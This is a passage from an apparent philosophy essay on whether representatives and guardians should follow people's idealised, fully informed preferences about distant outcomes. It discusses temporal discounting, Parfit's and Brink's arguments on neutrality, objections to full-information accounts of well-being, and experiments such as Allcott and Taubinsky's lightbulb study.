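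This experiment tests neither of the psychological claims directly. All the groups could see how their choice would affect the next one, but most of those without a spokesperson still took the money, so seeing the consequences was evidently not enough for them. The spokesperson may have made the later groups harder to ignore, as a reminder would, or may have argued for them because that was the job. In the second case, the result is better evidence of how institutions could protect future people than of what present people would want if they were better informed. Premise 5 would not justify appointing such a spokesperson, because it requires a representative to follow the idealised preferences of the people alive now. The justification would have to be that the later groups have a claim of their own.

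### From small sums to a flood barrier

The experiments on money involve smaller stakes than a twenty-year decision, and they also offer high interest for waiting. Even the least generous offer in the first study by Read and colleagues, £8 today or £8.40 in twenty weeks, pays about 14% a year. The choice between £5.50 today and £7.50 in 61 days pays more than 500%. Someone who discounted everything at 13% a year would always take the later payment and look perfectly patient, yet would give an outcome in twenty years less than 9% of the weight of the same outcome today. Reminders that lead people to accept 500% interest may therefore not make them care more about outcomes twenty years away. Choices about money can also reflect calculation errors like those Enke and colleagues found, which a reminder does not correct.

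The scenarios about lives and extinction have more realistic stakes, but participants didn't actually give up anything by choosing the future. When Read and colleagues paid people according to their choices, the reminder had a smaller effect than in most of their hypothetical studies. This may be because the paid participants were Stanford students, but real sacrifices could plausibly also make people harder to persuade.

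There is also reason to expect a larger effect outside the laboratory, because the reminders mostly repeated what participants already knew or could easily infer. But Nora learned something new when she heard about the strip of land, so she had more to correct than a person who overlooked a zero. None of these experiments told people a surprising and true fact about what a present choice would rule out, though Seed's argument is mostly about such facts.

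A better test would use a real decision. A council could send all residents the costs of its plans for the strip of land, and send a random half a map of what each plan would leave possible in 2046. It could then ask everyone how much extra tax they would pay to keep the land empty. To learn about reflective equilibrium, it would have to return some weeks later, show everyone the map and the strongest arguments on both sides, and ask whether they stood by their answers. The studies of reminders recorded people's responses soon after they read the text, so they can't show whether people would endorse those responses after more thought.

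Until someone runs such a test, a representative has only group results to work with. When the share of students who would save the 200 later lives rises from 28% to 63%, about a third of the students have probably changed their answer because of the reminder, and more than a third still prefer to save the 100 lives now. An official who assumes that every resident would care more about the 2040s would be right about some residents but wrong about others, who might see the consequences clearly and still choose the high street.

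## Whether a fully informed person could still care less about later times

Some students still chose to save 100 lives now after reading what this would give up. Some of them may have misunderstood the choice, but others may have understood it fully and cared less about lives 25 years away. Anyone in the second group would be a problem for premise 3, because they made no mistake that information could correct.

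### Ann and Ben

Suppose that Ann and Ben are both 45, and each has a damaged knee that does not hurt yet. A surgeon can repair it this month, but the painful recovery will lower their well-being by 10 units. Without the repair, the knee will fail when they are 65 and they will lose 40 units. Both have refused the operation so far because they assumed that the surgeon could do it nearly as well once the knee began to hurt, so they expected to lose only about 5 units at 65 by waiting.

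The surgeon now tells them that the repair will soon be impossible and introduces them to older patients who can no longer climb stairs. Ann books the operation. She never cared less about being 65 than about being 45. A false belief had made her act as if she did, which is as-if discounting, and she stopped once the belief was corrected.

Ben now believes everything Ann believes, and he still refuses the operation. He discounts his own future well-being at 9% a year, so a loss of 40 units in twenty years counts for about 7 today, which is less than the 10 he would lose by having the operation.

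Doubt that he will live to benefit can't by itself explain Ben's discount rate, because he would have to think he had only an 18% chance of living to 65. Pettigrew (2018) makes the same point in *Choosing for Changing Selves* about someone who prefers one block of chocolate today to two in a week. If the risk of dying first were the only reason, that person would have to put it at 50%.

Ben's rate is plausible. In *Time Bias and Altruism*, Sung suspects that many people would take a two-day skiing holiday this year over a three-day one in five years. Ben would too, since at 9% a year the three days count for about 1.95 days now. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) described a similar character called Proximus, who cares less about later pains just because they are later. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly and does not regret this attitude. Parfit believed many real people are like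 this, though his argument did not depend on it.

The surgeon's information raised the weight Ben gives the later pain from about 1 to 7. Premise 3, as Seed states it, is therefore true of him, since it requires only that people would give later outcomes more weight. But the extra weight doesn't change his choice. He would have had the operation if his discount rate had been below 7.2% a year. Premise 3 can support different decisions even if no one becomes perfectly neutral about time, provided that few people are as impatient as Ben.

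### The case for temporal neutrality

Temporal neutrality is the view that the date of a good or harm does not by itself affect how much it should count. If rationality requires it, Ben is making a mistake even though he has his facts right. Sidgwick wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". Rawls agreed and regarded neutrality as part of being rational. Brink (2010) explains in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* that neutrality still allows people to treat some years differently from others. They may discount for uncertainty, or save more for a period when they will be better able to enjoy life. They may also prefer a life that improves to one that gets worse, if the improvement makes the whole life better.

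The main argument against caring less about later times is that postponing a pain changes nothing that makes it bad. Parfit (1995) said in an interview that a later ordeal will not be any less painful at the time, "or any less ours". Ben's knee will hurt at 65 as much as it would hurt now, and he will be the one in pain.

Brink also argues that people are compensated for sacrifices they make for their own future. If Ben goes through a painful recovery at 45, he gets the benefit himself at 65, so nobody has suffered for someone else's sake. Brink thinks this is why prudence can require sacrifices for one's own later benefit that it cannot require for other people's.

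Defenders of neutrality also point to regret. In one of Parfit's examples, he decides that in five minutes he will tear a plaster off his leg in one go. When the time comes, he changes his mind and eases it off hair by hair. Brink, drawing on Plato's *Protagoras*, treats this kind of reversal as evidence of irrationality. He distrusts the judgment made at the time because the person favoured the quick method beforehand and will wish afterwards that they had used it.

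### How Ben can reply

The argument from reversal does not work against Ben, because he discounts at a constant rate. The relative weight he gives to two future dates never changes, so at 25 he would have made the same choice as at 45. He will change his mind only after the chance has gone. If he gives past discomfort its full weight, at about 49 he will start to wish he had chosen the operation.

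Ben can foresee this regret and still ask why his older self's judgment should count for more than his present one. His older self also judges from a particular moment, when he no longer has to face the recovery. Parfit adds that an attitude can be bad for someone without being irrational, as grief often is. If so, Ben's regret shows at most that he would be better off with a different attitude.

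On Hume's view, Ben's discounting is a basic preference, and no fact about knees can refute it. Pettigrew observes that economists tend to share Hume's view. They look for cases in which impatience makes people lose things they value, rather than objecting to impatience itself.

Parfit thought that the argument that later pain is no less painful was excellent, but that self-interested people could not use it against someone like Ben. They give other people's pain less weight even though it is no less painful, so Ben can ask why he may not do the same with later pain.

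Brink answers that in Ben's case the same person gets the compensation. Ben could object that the benefit goes to him at 65, not to the man of 45 who has to limp for a month. Brink replies that stages of a life are the wrong things to compensate. A momentary stage does not last long enough to receive anything, and longer stretches overlap, so nobody could say which of them had been repaid. Brink thinks that the present self acts for the whole person, much as a few officials act for a nation. On this view, a guardian who defers to Ben at 45 is taking instructions from another representative who neglects part of the person he represents. The view is attractive, but Ben can agree that he will be the same person at 65 without accepting that he must care equally about every part of his life.

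Strict neutrality also conflicts with most people's preference for a painful operation to be in the past rather than the future, even if the past one was worse. In Parfit's example, he would rather have had a ten-hour operation without anaesthetic yesterday than face a one-hour operation later today. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, concludes from such cases that Sidgwick was "almost certainly mistaken" to think that equal concern for all times is a prominent part of the common notion of rationality.

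Some philosophers respond that preferring pain to be in the past is irrational too. *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty 2015) gives the example of Victoria, who decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank are her fair share. But she minds five past hours only as much as one future hour, so once she has finished, her sacrifice seems to her a fifth of what she intended. One can also accept the preference for past pain and still condemn Ben, because being in the past is different from being far in the future. Parfit argued that this position is hard to defend, because anyone who allows one exception to neutrality between times needs a principle that excludes the other.

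### Indifference to Tuesdays

Ben's concern at least declines gradually with distance in time. Parfit also imagined a man who cares equally about his whole future, except that he does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day and that he will be the one who feels it. Parfit considered him plainly irrational and compared the bias towards the near with the man's attitude.

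To be coherent, this man can't believe that equal pains always matter equally while ignoring pain on Tuesdays, and his indifference can't depend on a false belief that pain is milder on that day. But he can adopt a principle with an exception for Tuesdays and endorse it after long reflection. He would then be in reflective equilibrium, and no further information would change his mind.

The philosopher Sharon Street has defended "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose strange values fit together perfectly. One is a man who does not care about his pain on future Tuesdays, and Street thinks he seems less irrational the more fully one imagines him. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that replies to Street, describes two ways to imagine him. In the first, his preferences change at midnight, and every Tuesday he tries to undo what he arranged for himself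 earlier, so the case begins to look like one person harming another. In the second, the man, called Indy, is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. He feels the pain with the detachment of a monk walking on hot coals, so he may not really suffer.

The post objects that Indy doesn't care about Tuesdays as such. If he lost track of the days in a dungeon, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. To separate suffering from the date, the post has him choose between intense suffering on a Tuesday, with his detachment somehow blocked, and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

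This is a good objection to using Indy to defend the original man, since Indy seems reasonable only because he suffers less. But it does not show that someone who chooses Tuesday is incoherent. Most people would call him irrational, and they may be right, but they would be applying a standard he does not hold. The same is true of Ben, whose preference is much more common.

### Caring less as psychological connections weaken

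Ben has offered no reason for his discounting, but Parfit suggested one for a similar attitude. People share many memories, beliefs and hopes with the person they will be next year, and fewer with the person they will be in twenty years. If these connections are part of the reason people care about their own future, it may be rational to care less as those connections weaken. Pettigrew compares this with caring more about a close friend than about a stranger. LSE's *Should We Delay Gratification?* argues that if closer bonds create stronger obligations to other people, they may also create stronger obligations between a person's present and later selves.

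Someone may discount the future because they expect to change, not because the date itself matters to them. Two people looking twenty years ahead can discount differently because one expects to change more. Information could then lower a person's concern for the future. A woman of 25 who learned how much people usually change by 45 might feel less responsible for her later self, the opposite of what premise 3 predicts. Bartels and Urminsky found that people value their future more when they feel connected to it, which suggests that such information could affect real choices.

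Brink has three replies. The first is that discounting by connection would give an addict less reason to recover the more thoroughly recovery would change them, although self-improvement is a central demand of prudence. Brink adds that people stay connected to their later selves through changes they make themselves. The second is that an unbroken chain of connections makes a life one person's life, even if few links run directly from age 45 to 65. The third is that every period of a life is equally part of it, just as distant cousins are equally members of a family and should share equally in what the whole family owns.

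The addict example is the most persuasive, because it shows that people have reason to care about a later self they will hardly resemble. The reply about the chain is weaker. It explains why Ben at 65 will be the same person, but Parfit suggested that being the same person may not be all that matters.

In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) argues that discounting by connection is irrational because others can exploit people who do it. As Pettigrew explains, some connections, such as the memory of scratching one's nose, fade within minutes, while others last for years. Concern therefore falls steeply at first and then slowly, which leads to changes of mind. Suppose a man always counts a chocolate bar tomorrow as half a bar today, and a bar the day after tomorrow as 0.4. He is due ten bars on Thursday and ten on Friday, and must eat each day's bars on that day.

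- On Wednesday he gives up four of Thursday's bars for six more on Friday, because he loses 2 and gains 2.4.
- On Thursday he gives up seven of Friday's bars for four more that day, because he loses 3.5 and gains 4.

He ends up with ten bars on Thursday and nine on Friday, one fewer than he started with. Pettigrew denies that this makes him irrational, and also rejects Ahmed's assumption that a rational person must discount tomorrow by the same amount every day. He argues that someone may be more connected to tomorrow's self on the day their first child is born than on an ordinary day.

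Nobody could exploit Ben in this way, because he discounts at a constant rate and so would always trade Thursday's bars for Friday's on the same terms. The test of exploitation therefore favours Ben, even though only the other man has a reason for his discounting. That reason would fit Ben's rate only if he expected to keep less than a fifth of his present connections by 65, which seems low for someone who is already 45.

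### What a guardian may do for each of them

Suppose instead that Ann and Ben were unconscious for the whole month when the surgeon could operate, and a guardian had to decide for them. Under premise 5, the guardian should consent to Ann's operation and refuse Ben's. Their earlier refusals looked identical, so the guardian would need to know more than what they had chosen. A guardian who assumed everyone was like Ann would put Ben through a recovery he would have refused if fully informed.

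Many people will think that the guardian should have Ben's knee repaired as well, and could argue that rationality requires temporal neutrality or that guardians must protect their patients' welfare whatever the patients would prefer. Either claim may be true, but it would also justify operating on Ann without asking what she would want if informed. Building neutrality into the definition of a fully informed person, as Rawls did with deliberative rationality, would only hide the fact that neutrality is an extra claim.

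The philosopher David Sobel tried to justify concern for the future using only what people care about. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, discusses his proposal with the example of a careless young mountaineer who does not mind what a fall would do to the rest of his life. According to Sobel, if people will have a reason to get something later, they have a reason now to help bring it about. For example, someone who will have a reason to want a sound knee at 65 already has a reason to get it repaired. Sobel says that following this principle serves a person's own concerns. Shemmer objects that this is circular, because the dispute is about whether later concerns should count now. The principle would also require someone who expects to become obsessed with money to start working towards that obsession today.

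Shemmer prefers the more modest view that people often misjudge what they currently care about, which can give them reason to adopt stable policies towards their future. This gives the guardian a reason to examine Ben's preferences more closely, since he may care more about being 65 than he thinks. If he doesn't, the guardian needs a claim about rationality or morality that goes beyond Ben's preferences.

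### Other people's later years

The knee affects only its owner, but many outcomes twenty years away affect other people. Most of the pupils at the primary school in 2046 have not been born yet. Brink's argument from compensation gives Ann no reason to care about them, because it applies only when the person who makes the sacrifice also gets the benefit.

Suppose a flood barrier would lower each resident's well-being by 10 units now and spare pupils in 2046 a loss equal to 40 units per resident. Ann gives strangers a tenth of the weight she gives herself, whether they are alive now or in 2046. Ben gives strangers half the weight he gives himself, and cares less about later times only within his own life.

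| | Weight of 40 units to oneself at 65 | Has the knee repaired? | Weight of 40 units to strangers in 2046 | Votes for the barrier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | Yes | 4 | No |
| Ben | 7 | No | 20 | Yes |

Ann votes against the barrier without discounting anything. People seem to be more neutral about time when they think about others, so Ben's combination is less odd than it may look. Parfit says he would be relieved to learn his own ordeal was over, but hardly comforted to learn that his mother's months of suffering were already past and that she had died. His example concerns past pain, so it is only indirect evidence about distant pain.

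If the council built the barrier despite Ann's idealised preferences, it would have to say that the pupils have a claim to protection however little she cares about them. Some philosophers think the argument for temporal neutrality leads to such a claim. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Brink discusses, argued that someone who ignores their own future fails to see the present as one time among others, just as someone who ignores other people fails to see themselves as one person among others. Rawls and Brink resist the comparison because a benefit to one person does not compensate another.

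That objection may allow Ann to put herself before strangers, but it gives her no reason to put today's strangers before those of 2046, since she gets no compensation for helping either group. If the council already spends her taxes on protecting children now at the school, it needs some other reason to refuse the same protection to a child who will be born in 2038.

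## Objections to letting the fully informed self decide

The surgeon corrected one false belief for Ann and Ben, and introduced them to patients who could show them what it meant. Full-information accounts of a person's good require far more, because the person must know everything relevant about every option and also feel its importance. Seed comes close to this standard because it gives priority to the preferences people would have if they knew all their options. Critics have found several faults in such accounts, and some remain even if the person has only one thing to learn.

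### From competent judges to ideal advisors

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces these accounts to John Stuart Mill, who thought the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both prefer. Sidgwick, from whom Rawls took deliberative rationality, required "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what it would be like to get what one wants. Nora would have to picture both the flooded school and the new high street as clearly as if she were standing there.

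In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a procedure for finding out what a person would want if better informed, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at moments when they could affect a desire, and the desires that survive count as rational. He limited the facts to those available at the time, roughly what the science of the day supports.

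Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) introduced the fully informed self as an ideal advisor to the actual person. As Shemmer reports Railton's formula in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), something is good for a person if and only if their fully informed self, thinking about the actual person's situation, would want the actual person to want it.

A simpler formula would ask what the informed self would want for itself. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, shows why this fails, using a case that Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player has lost so badly that she wants to smash her opponent with her racket. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. If the actual player tried that, she could not stop herself from hitting her opponent. An advisor who takes her temper into account would want her to leave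 the court and calm down. Under the simpler formula, nobody would have a reason to look anything up either, since someone who already knows everything has no use for information.

Railton's formula has a similar difficulty with the strip of land. In the earlier example, without discounting, the town does better to wait, because by 2046 it will know how fast the sea is rising. A fully informed resident already knows. If the sea will hardly rise, she wants the actual residents to vote for houses now, because building sooner gains the town more. But the actual residents don't know how much the sea will rise, and on their evidence they should wait. Shemmer argues that what an informed self could reasonably want a person to want depends on what it could reliably tell them. Nobody can reliably tell today's voters the sea level of 2046, so advice for them has to start from the best evidence available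 now.

An advisor must also decide which of the person's desires to leave alone. Under Tubert's rule, the advisor scrutinises desires that depend on other desires and accepts the rest. Nora puts the high street first because she thinks the barrier can wait, so her advisor may correct that preference. Ben's weaker concern for later years depends on nothing else he wants, so his advisor would accept it and tell him to skip the operation.

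A representative could take a simpler approach and correct only one identified mistake. Under this rule, the council works out what Nora would prefer if she knew about the strip of land but were otherwise exactly as she is. Full idealisation requires the council to work out what she would prefer if she had Sidgwick's perfect forecast of every option.

### Lives that nobody can compare from the inside

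Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the full-information approach unworkable because he did not see how anyone could know what each possible life would be like for the actual person. If the informed self only reads about a life, it misses whatever people can learn only by experience. If it lives through the possible lives in turn, it comes to each one with memories that the actual person would not have. In Sobel's example, someone who has already kissed many times cannot find out what a kiss would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone.

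Perhaps the advisor could forget each life before starting another. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post that reconstructs Sobel's argument step by step, treats this case separately and objects that the advisor may judge the same lives differently at different times, with nothing to settle which judgment is correct.

Suppose that in one future the town builds on the strip, and a woman who moves into one of the houses is Nora's closest friend at sixty. In the other, the strip stays empty, and Nora walks there every morning with someone else. An advisor who had lived through the first future would miss the friend in the second, but a Nora who had lived only in the second would not. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limits removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Nora may love her friend as she does partly because she has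 no memory of the other companion.

This problem is less serious if an account may leave some lives unranked. One commenter under Gwern's post compared it to baldness. A good definition of baldness need not classify every head as bald or not bald, and if Nora's informed selves disagree about which of two lives is better, perhaps neither is. Another commenter found it obvious that a day with a good book is better than a day under attack from angry baboons. The council can use clear cases like this. Nora's informed selves may disagree about her friends, but they would surely agree that a flood at the school is bad.

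The modest rule mostly avoids Sobel's objection, because Nora doesn't have to live through another life to learn that the owner is about to sell the strip. The objection still applies when the one thing a person doesn't know is what an experience is like. For example, a guardian may have to guess whether an unconscious patient would accept an operation that saves her life but leaves her blind. The patient might give one answer while she can still see and another after ten years of blindness, when she would know what being blind is like but would have forgotten some of what it was like to see.

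### An advisor the person would not listen to

Sobel also suggested that the advisor might find the actual person so pitiful that it wished them dead. Gwern dismissed this as imagining an ideal judge with human failings. But the advisor has to be a version of the person, or its wishes would have nothing to do with them. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubted that a fully informed advisor could be. Rosati thought the information needed for a "birds-eye point of view" over all their possible lives would change people so much that their informed selves might have no authority over who they are now, although people often think they could choose well from such a view.

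Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, explains the objection with the example of a person who freely points out friends' faults. To know how much this hurts, the fully informed advisor must be able to feel for the friends. The actual person may be unable to, and so may not care what the advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants them to. Rosati also questioned whether such an advisor could exist, because appreciating both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute insensitivity would require the advisor to change so completely between them that no settled character remained to prefer either.

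According to Norlin, this makes the advisor hard to imagine but does not prove that one is impossible. Norlin considers it an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies more directly that a person's ideals are also part of their motivations. For example, a tactless person who wishes they were kinder has a reason of their own to listen to an advisor who feels what the person's friends feel.

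Beaulieu's reply works for Nora if she would like to be someone who thinks about the pupils of 2046. If she wouldn't, an advisor who has come to care about them is like the chocolate-lover, and the council would need a justification based on the pupils' own claim to protection. Rosati's objection is also a little weaker here because Nora will change over twenty years anyway. If she is likely to have a grandchild at the school by then, an advisor who already worries about the school may resemble the person she will become.

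Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments concern an advisor who knows everything. Rosati linked a person's good to what they care about under "ordinary optimal conditions", when they are free of emotional distress and know the available information. Nora is in those conditions the day after she hears about the strip, and she has kept her own character. The modest rule is therefore close to something Rosati could accept, except in the rare case where a single fact transforms the person who learns it.

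### Asking for less information

*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) begins with changes of mind that seem to be obvious improvements. A thirsty person stops wanting the liquid in a glass on learning that it is poison. A spectator who wants to see a man hanged changes their mind on learning that he is the defence attorney. Each needs only one fact, which raises the question of whether an account of a person's good could require less than full information.

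Brandt limited the information to the science of the day, but Loeb thought this made a person's good depend implausibly on when they lived. Suppose that in 1910 a popular tonic slowly poisoned the people who drank it, and no scientist could have detected this. Customers fully informed by the science of 1910 would still have wanted the tonic, so Brandt's restriction would imply that it was good for them even though it was killing them.

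This objection is convincing against a definition of what is good for people, but much weaker against a rule for representatives. A father who gave his children the tonic in 1910 harmed them, but he was not a bad guardian, since he had no way to know it would harm them. Premise 5 is a rule for deciding on behalf of others, and people can only decide with the information they can get.

In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy drops the hypothetical person and argues that people benefit when the desires they actually have are satisfied. The thirsty person actually wants to quench their thirst, and poison is a bad way to do it. Nora wants children to be safe, so under Murphy's theory a council can correct her belief about the strip without asking what an idealised Nora would want. He adds that Sobel and Rosati attack a requirement of full information, and that a theory with a more modest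 requirement might avoid their objections.

People's actual desires leave out things they would value but have never considered. Sobel's example is someone who would love pineapple but has no desire to taste it. One could answer that this person already wants to enjoy their food, and pineapple is a means to that. This answer is less convincing for a resident who has never thought about the children of 2046 but would come to care about them for their own sake. Murphy's repair therefore suits the modest reading of premise 3, in which people already care about later years, better than the ambitious reading, in which information gives them a new concern.

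### If wanting something makes it good, why correct the wanting?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch argued that these theories have no good reason to prefer informed desires. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to change the battery in their watch, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be right and a new battery would be pointless. Subjectivists hold that things are good for people because they want them. Enoch argued that this makes desires like a watch that determines the time, and that anyone who tries to make them more accurate is assuming that some things are good or bad regardless of what people want.

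Sobel, despite his earlier criticisms, replied on the subjectivists' behalf. He agreed that an informed person has something to get right, but said it is what the option would be like, an ordinary fact rather than a fact about value. According to Sobel, a desire based on a false picture of an option is not really for the option as it is. He compared full-information accounts to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the taster's palate between flavours, check that she is equally hungry for each one and vary the order. They need no view about which flavour ought to win, because they are only helping her find out what each one tastes like.

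Nora's original preference fits this description well. She wanted a new high street in a town that could still build a barrier in fifteen years, but that was not one of her options.

In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch continued to press the objection, noting that philosophers who reduce value to people's responses rarely count all of people's actual responses. A critic can make the same complaint against Sobel. Nora's wish for the high street was an actual desire, and Sobel admits that people have such desires even when they are misinformed. He has explained how informed desires differ from the others, but a subjectivist who starts from what people want still has to say why the difference affects what is good for them. For Nora the answer is fairly simple, since nobody can give her the town she had in mind. The question is harder for a resident who pictured both plans correctly,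 preferred the high street, and then changed her mind after watching a film about a flood, because her first preference was also for a real option.

Enoch's challenge also applies to the modest rule, because he made the same demand of theories that correct only people's beliefs about how to get what they basically want. Representatives can avoid the challenge if they treat Nora's informed preferences as evidence of what is good for her, not as what makes it good. They would then have reason to inform her preferences for the same reason that the owner of a watch changes its battery, which is to make it more reliable. But other evidence could outweigh those preferences, so Premise 4 would make idealised preferences useful rather than central. A guardian who was sure that a sound knee at 65 would be good for Ben, whatever he wanted, could overrule even his fully informed refusal.

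### Choosing how to idealise

Even if a representative has good reason to improve a person's preferences, there are many ways to do it. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, mentions several, including full information, vivid imagination, greater consistency and a debate among many copies of the person. These methods may produce versions of the person who want different things.

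The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who shows him an ideal world full of tiny mirror-like machines with light bouncing between them. This world is probably not conscious, and galaxy Joe can explain its appeal only by saying that it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz. He warns Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith wonders whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has simply become an alien. If a robot had a goal written into its program, one could check that a cleverer version still had the same goal. Human values are not written down in one place, so Carlsmith has nothing to check galaxy Joe against.

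Much smaller changes raise the same doubt. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. After reading it, she would say it had opened her eyes, but beforehand she thinks of it as brainwashing. To work out her idealised preferences, she has to decide whether her informed self has read the book.

It is hard to choose a method of idealising people's preferences without relying on someone's values. Knowing all the facts does not settle a conflict between two things a person basically wants. The other conditions also depend on values, since somebody has to decide, for example, that people should reflect calmly rather than passionately. Asking the person which method they favour may not help, because they may be undecided or may choose one that they would reject if they knew more. If the method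 is whichever one their idealised self would approve, almost any method would qualify, since even a person brainwashed into wanting nothing but paperclips could be grateful for the brainwashing.

Carlsmith considers the replies that most reasonable methods might lead to similar conclusions and that, if they do not, people may be able to tolerate some vagueness. For example, he doubts that any remotely plausible idealised version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. Commenting on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested taking "baby steps", small improvements that each put the person in a better position to approve the next. He thought this would help most at the start, when some improvements are obvious, but that the hard questions would remain afterwards.

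Taking baby steps means applying the modest rule many times. This is safer than a single leap to galaxy Joe, but the egoist novel could change its reader one short chapter at a time, leaving her glad to continue after each. She could endorse every step and still become someone she would have dreaded becoming. It would help to ask her at the beginning about the final result as well as the next step.

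Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are only advisors. When a friend worried that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self. People have to decide which advisors to trust, and they partly create their own values by deciding. This is a reasonable position for someone making their own choices, but it does not help a guardian much, because premise 5 applies only when the principal cannot choose. If the guardian picks the advisor, the guardian's values enter the decision.

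Carlsmith describes one case that needs very little idealisation. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot that aliens built. Alfred is wrong about the puppy whatever method he would favour for examining his values. Carlsmith contrasts him with Denny, who knows that $10,000 could save several lives but is inclined to buy a grand piano. Denny would give the money away if he pictured those lives more vividly. He has no false belief to correct, so anyone who prefers the judgment he would make then has already made a choice about how to idealise him. Nora's mistake about the strip is like Alfred's, so the modest rule can handle it.

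### Presenting twenty years

Choices about the 2040s make full idealisation especially difficult. Suppose that Nora's town takes one yes-or-no vote a year for twenty years, and that each pattern of votes leads to a different future. That makes 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible futures. If Nora spent an hour on each, working eight hours every day, she would need about 359 years. Loeb similarly worried that learning enough could take several lifetimes. Gwern answers that this is a problem only for human learners, and that an imaginary advisor can be as quick as the theory requires. This answer may save the definition of a person's good, but it doesn't give a council an advisor it can actually consult.

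Most of the votes, like the one about repainting the pier, will not affect later votes. If only three of the twenty limit what the town can do afterwards, the council can present eight futures. It has then decided for Nora which differences matter, and she might have disagreed. It also has to choose one of 40,320 orders in which to show them. Carlsmith thinks the order could matter even to someone who eventually learns everything, because what people read or experience first can shape how they respond to the rest. A council that tells Nora one fact about the strip doesn't have to choose an order, but it still decides which fact to tell her.

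Showing people the future vividly can also mislead them. As in Gabaix and Laibson's model, people may picture distant events too poorly to respond to their true size, so a film of the flooded school could correct a real weakness. But the film presents the flood as certain. If the chance is one in two, and Nora sees no film of the equally likely future in which the sea hardly rises and the town has gone without a high street for nothing, she may end up with a less accurate view than she had before. Schubert and colleagues' description of a utopia to their participants has the same defect.

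Carlsmith suggests that one sign of illegitimate persuasion is that it would have worked whatever its content. If a well-made film about the declining high street would move Nora just as far in the other direction, then the filmmaking is probably persuading her, and the council has learned little about what she would want if she saw both options clearly. This test has limits. Carlsmith notes that people would also have loved a different home town or family if they had grown up elsewhere, and few would call that brainwashing.

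### When one correction is too few

The modest rule avoids the worst of these problems, but it can go wrong in a way that full idealisation cannot. Suppose Nora's neighbour Tom would lose 10 units of well-being if the town built the barrier now, and 40 in a flood, counting his concern for the pupils. He believes the chance of a flood is 50%, but it is actually 15%. Like Nora, he also believes the town can build the barrier later, so he votes against building it now.

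If the council tells Tom only about the strip of land, he will expect the barrier to save him 20, half of 40, and will vote for it. If it also tells him the true chance of a flood, he will expect to save 6 and will vote against it. His two mistakes had cancelled out, so his surface preference already matched the one he would have with both corrected. By correcting only one, the council would move him away from what he would want if he were better informed.

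The council should therefore look for other mistakes that affect the same vote before it relies on a single correction. It cannot look for all of them without attempting full idealisation, but it can honestly stop once it has checked for errors on both sides. If it knows that Tom exaggerates the danger but corrects only his belief about the strip because it wants the barrier, it is using his ignorance to get his vote.

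## Ways to estimate what informed people would prefer

Once the council has decided which of Nora's beliefs to correct, it still has to infer how she would then vote, because it cannot observe a preference she does not yet have. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, and each depends on an assumption that is hard to check.

### Informing a random sample

The most direct method is to give the missing facts to a random sample of people and treat their choices as the standard for everyone else. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, used this method to study lightbulbs. A compact fluorescent bulb saved an American household about $5 a year compared with an incandescent bulb, but in 2010 compact fluorescents filled only 28% of the sockets that could take them. Some households may not have known about the savings, while others may have known and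 disliked the bulbs.

In an online experiment, 1,533 Americans each had $10 to spend on either one fluorescent bulb or four incandescent ones. Most made fifteen choices at different prices, read two screens of information, and then made the fifteen choices again. The experimenters carried out one of each person's choices. The treatment group learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, including electricity. The control group read about sales trends and the number of bulbs in American buildings.

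The information raised the premium that people would pay for the fluorescent bulb over the incandescent ones by an average of $2.30, from $2.90 to roughly $5. At equal prices, about 77% of the informed group chose it, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. This response was modest, given that the bulb would save $40. Someone who cared only about the money would have to discount the savings at more than 90% a year to value them so little. A simpler explanation is that many people disliked the fluorescent bulbs, which contain mercury and take time to warm up. Informed people can therefore reject an option with long-term benefits for reasons unrelated to time.

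These choices can serve as the standard only if the information is what Allcott and Taubinsky call a "pure nudge", meaning that everyone takes it in and it affects them in no other way. They regard this assumption as perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. The treatment group had to answer a quiz about the savings, but only about 30% later gave an accurate figure for the savings on electricity. The information had a 34% larger effect on those people, so the average effect for the whole group may understate the effect of full understanding.

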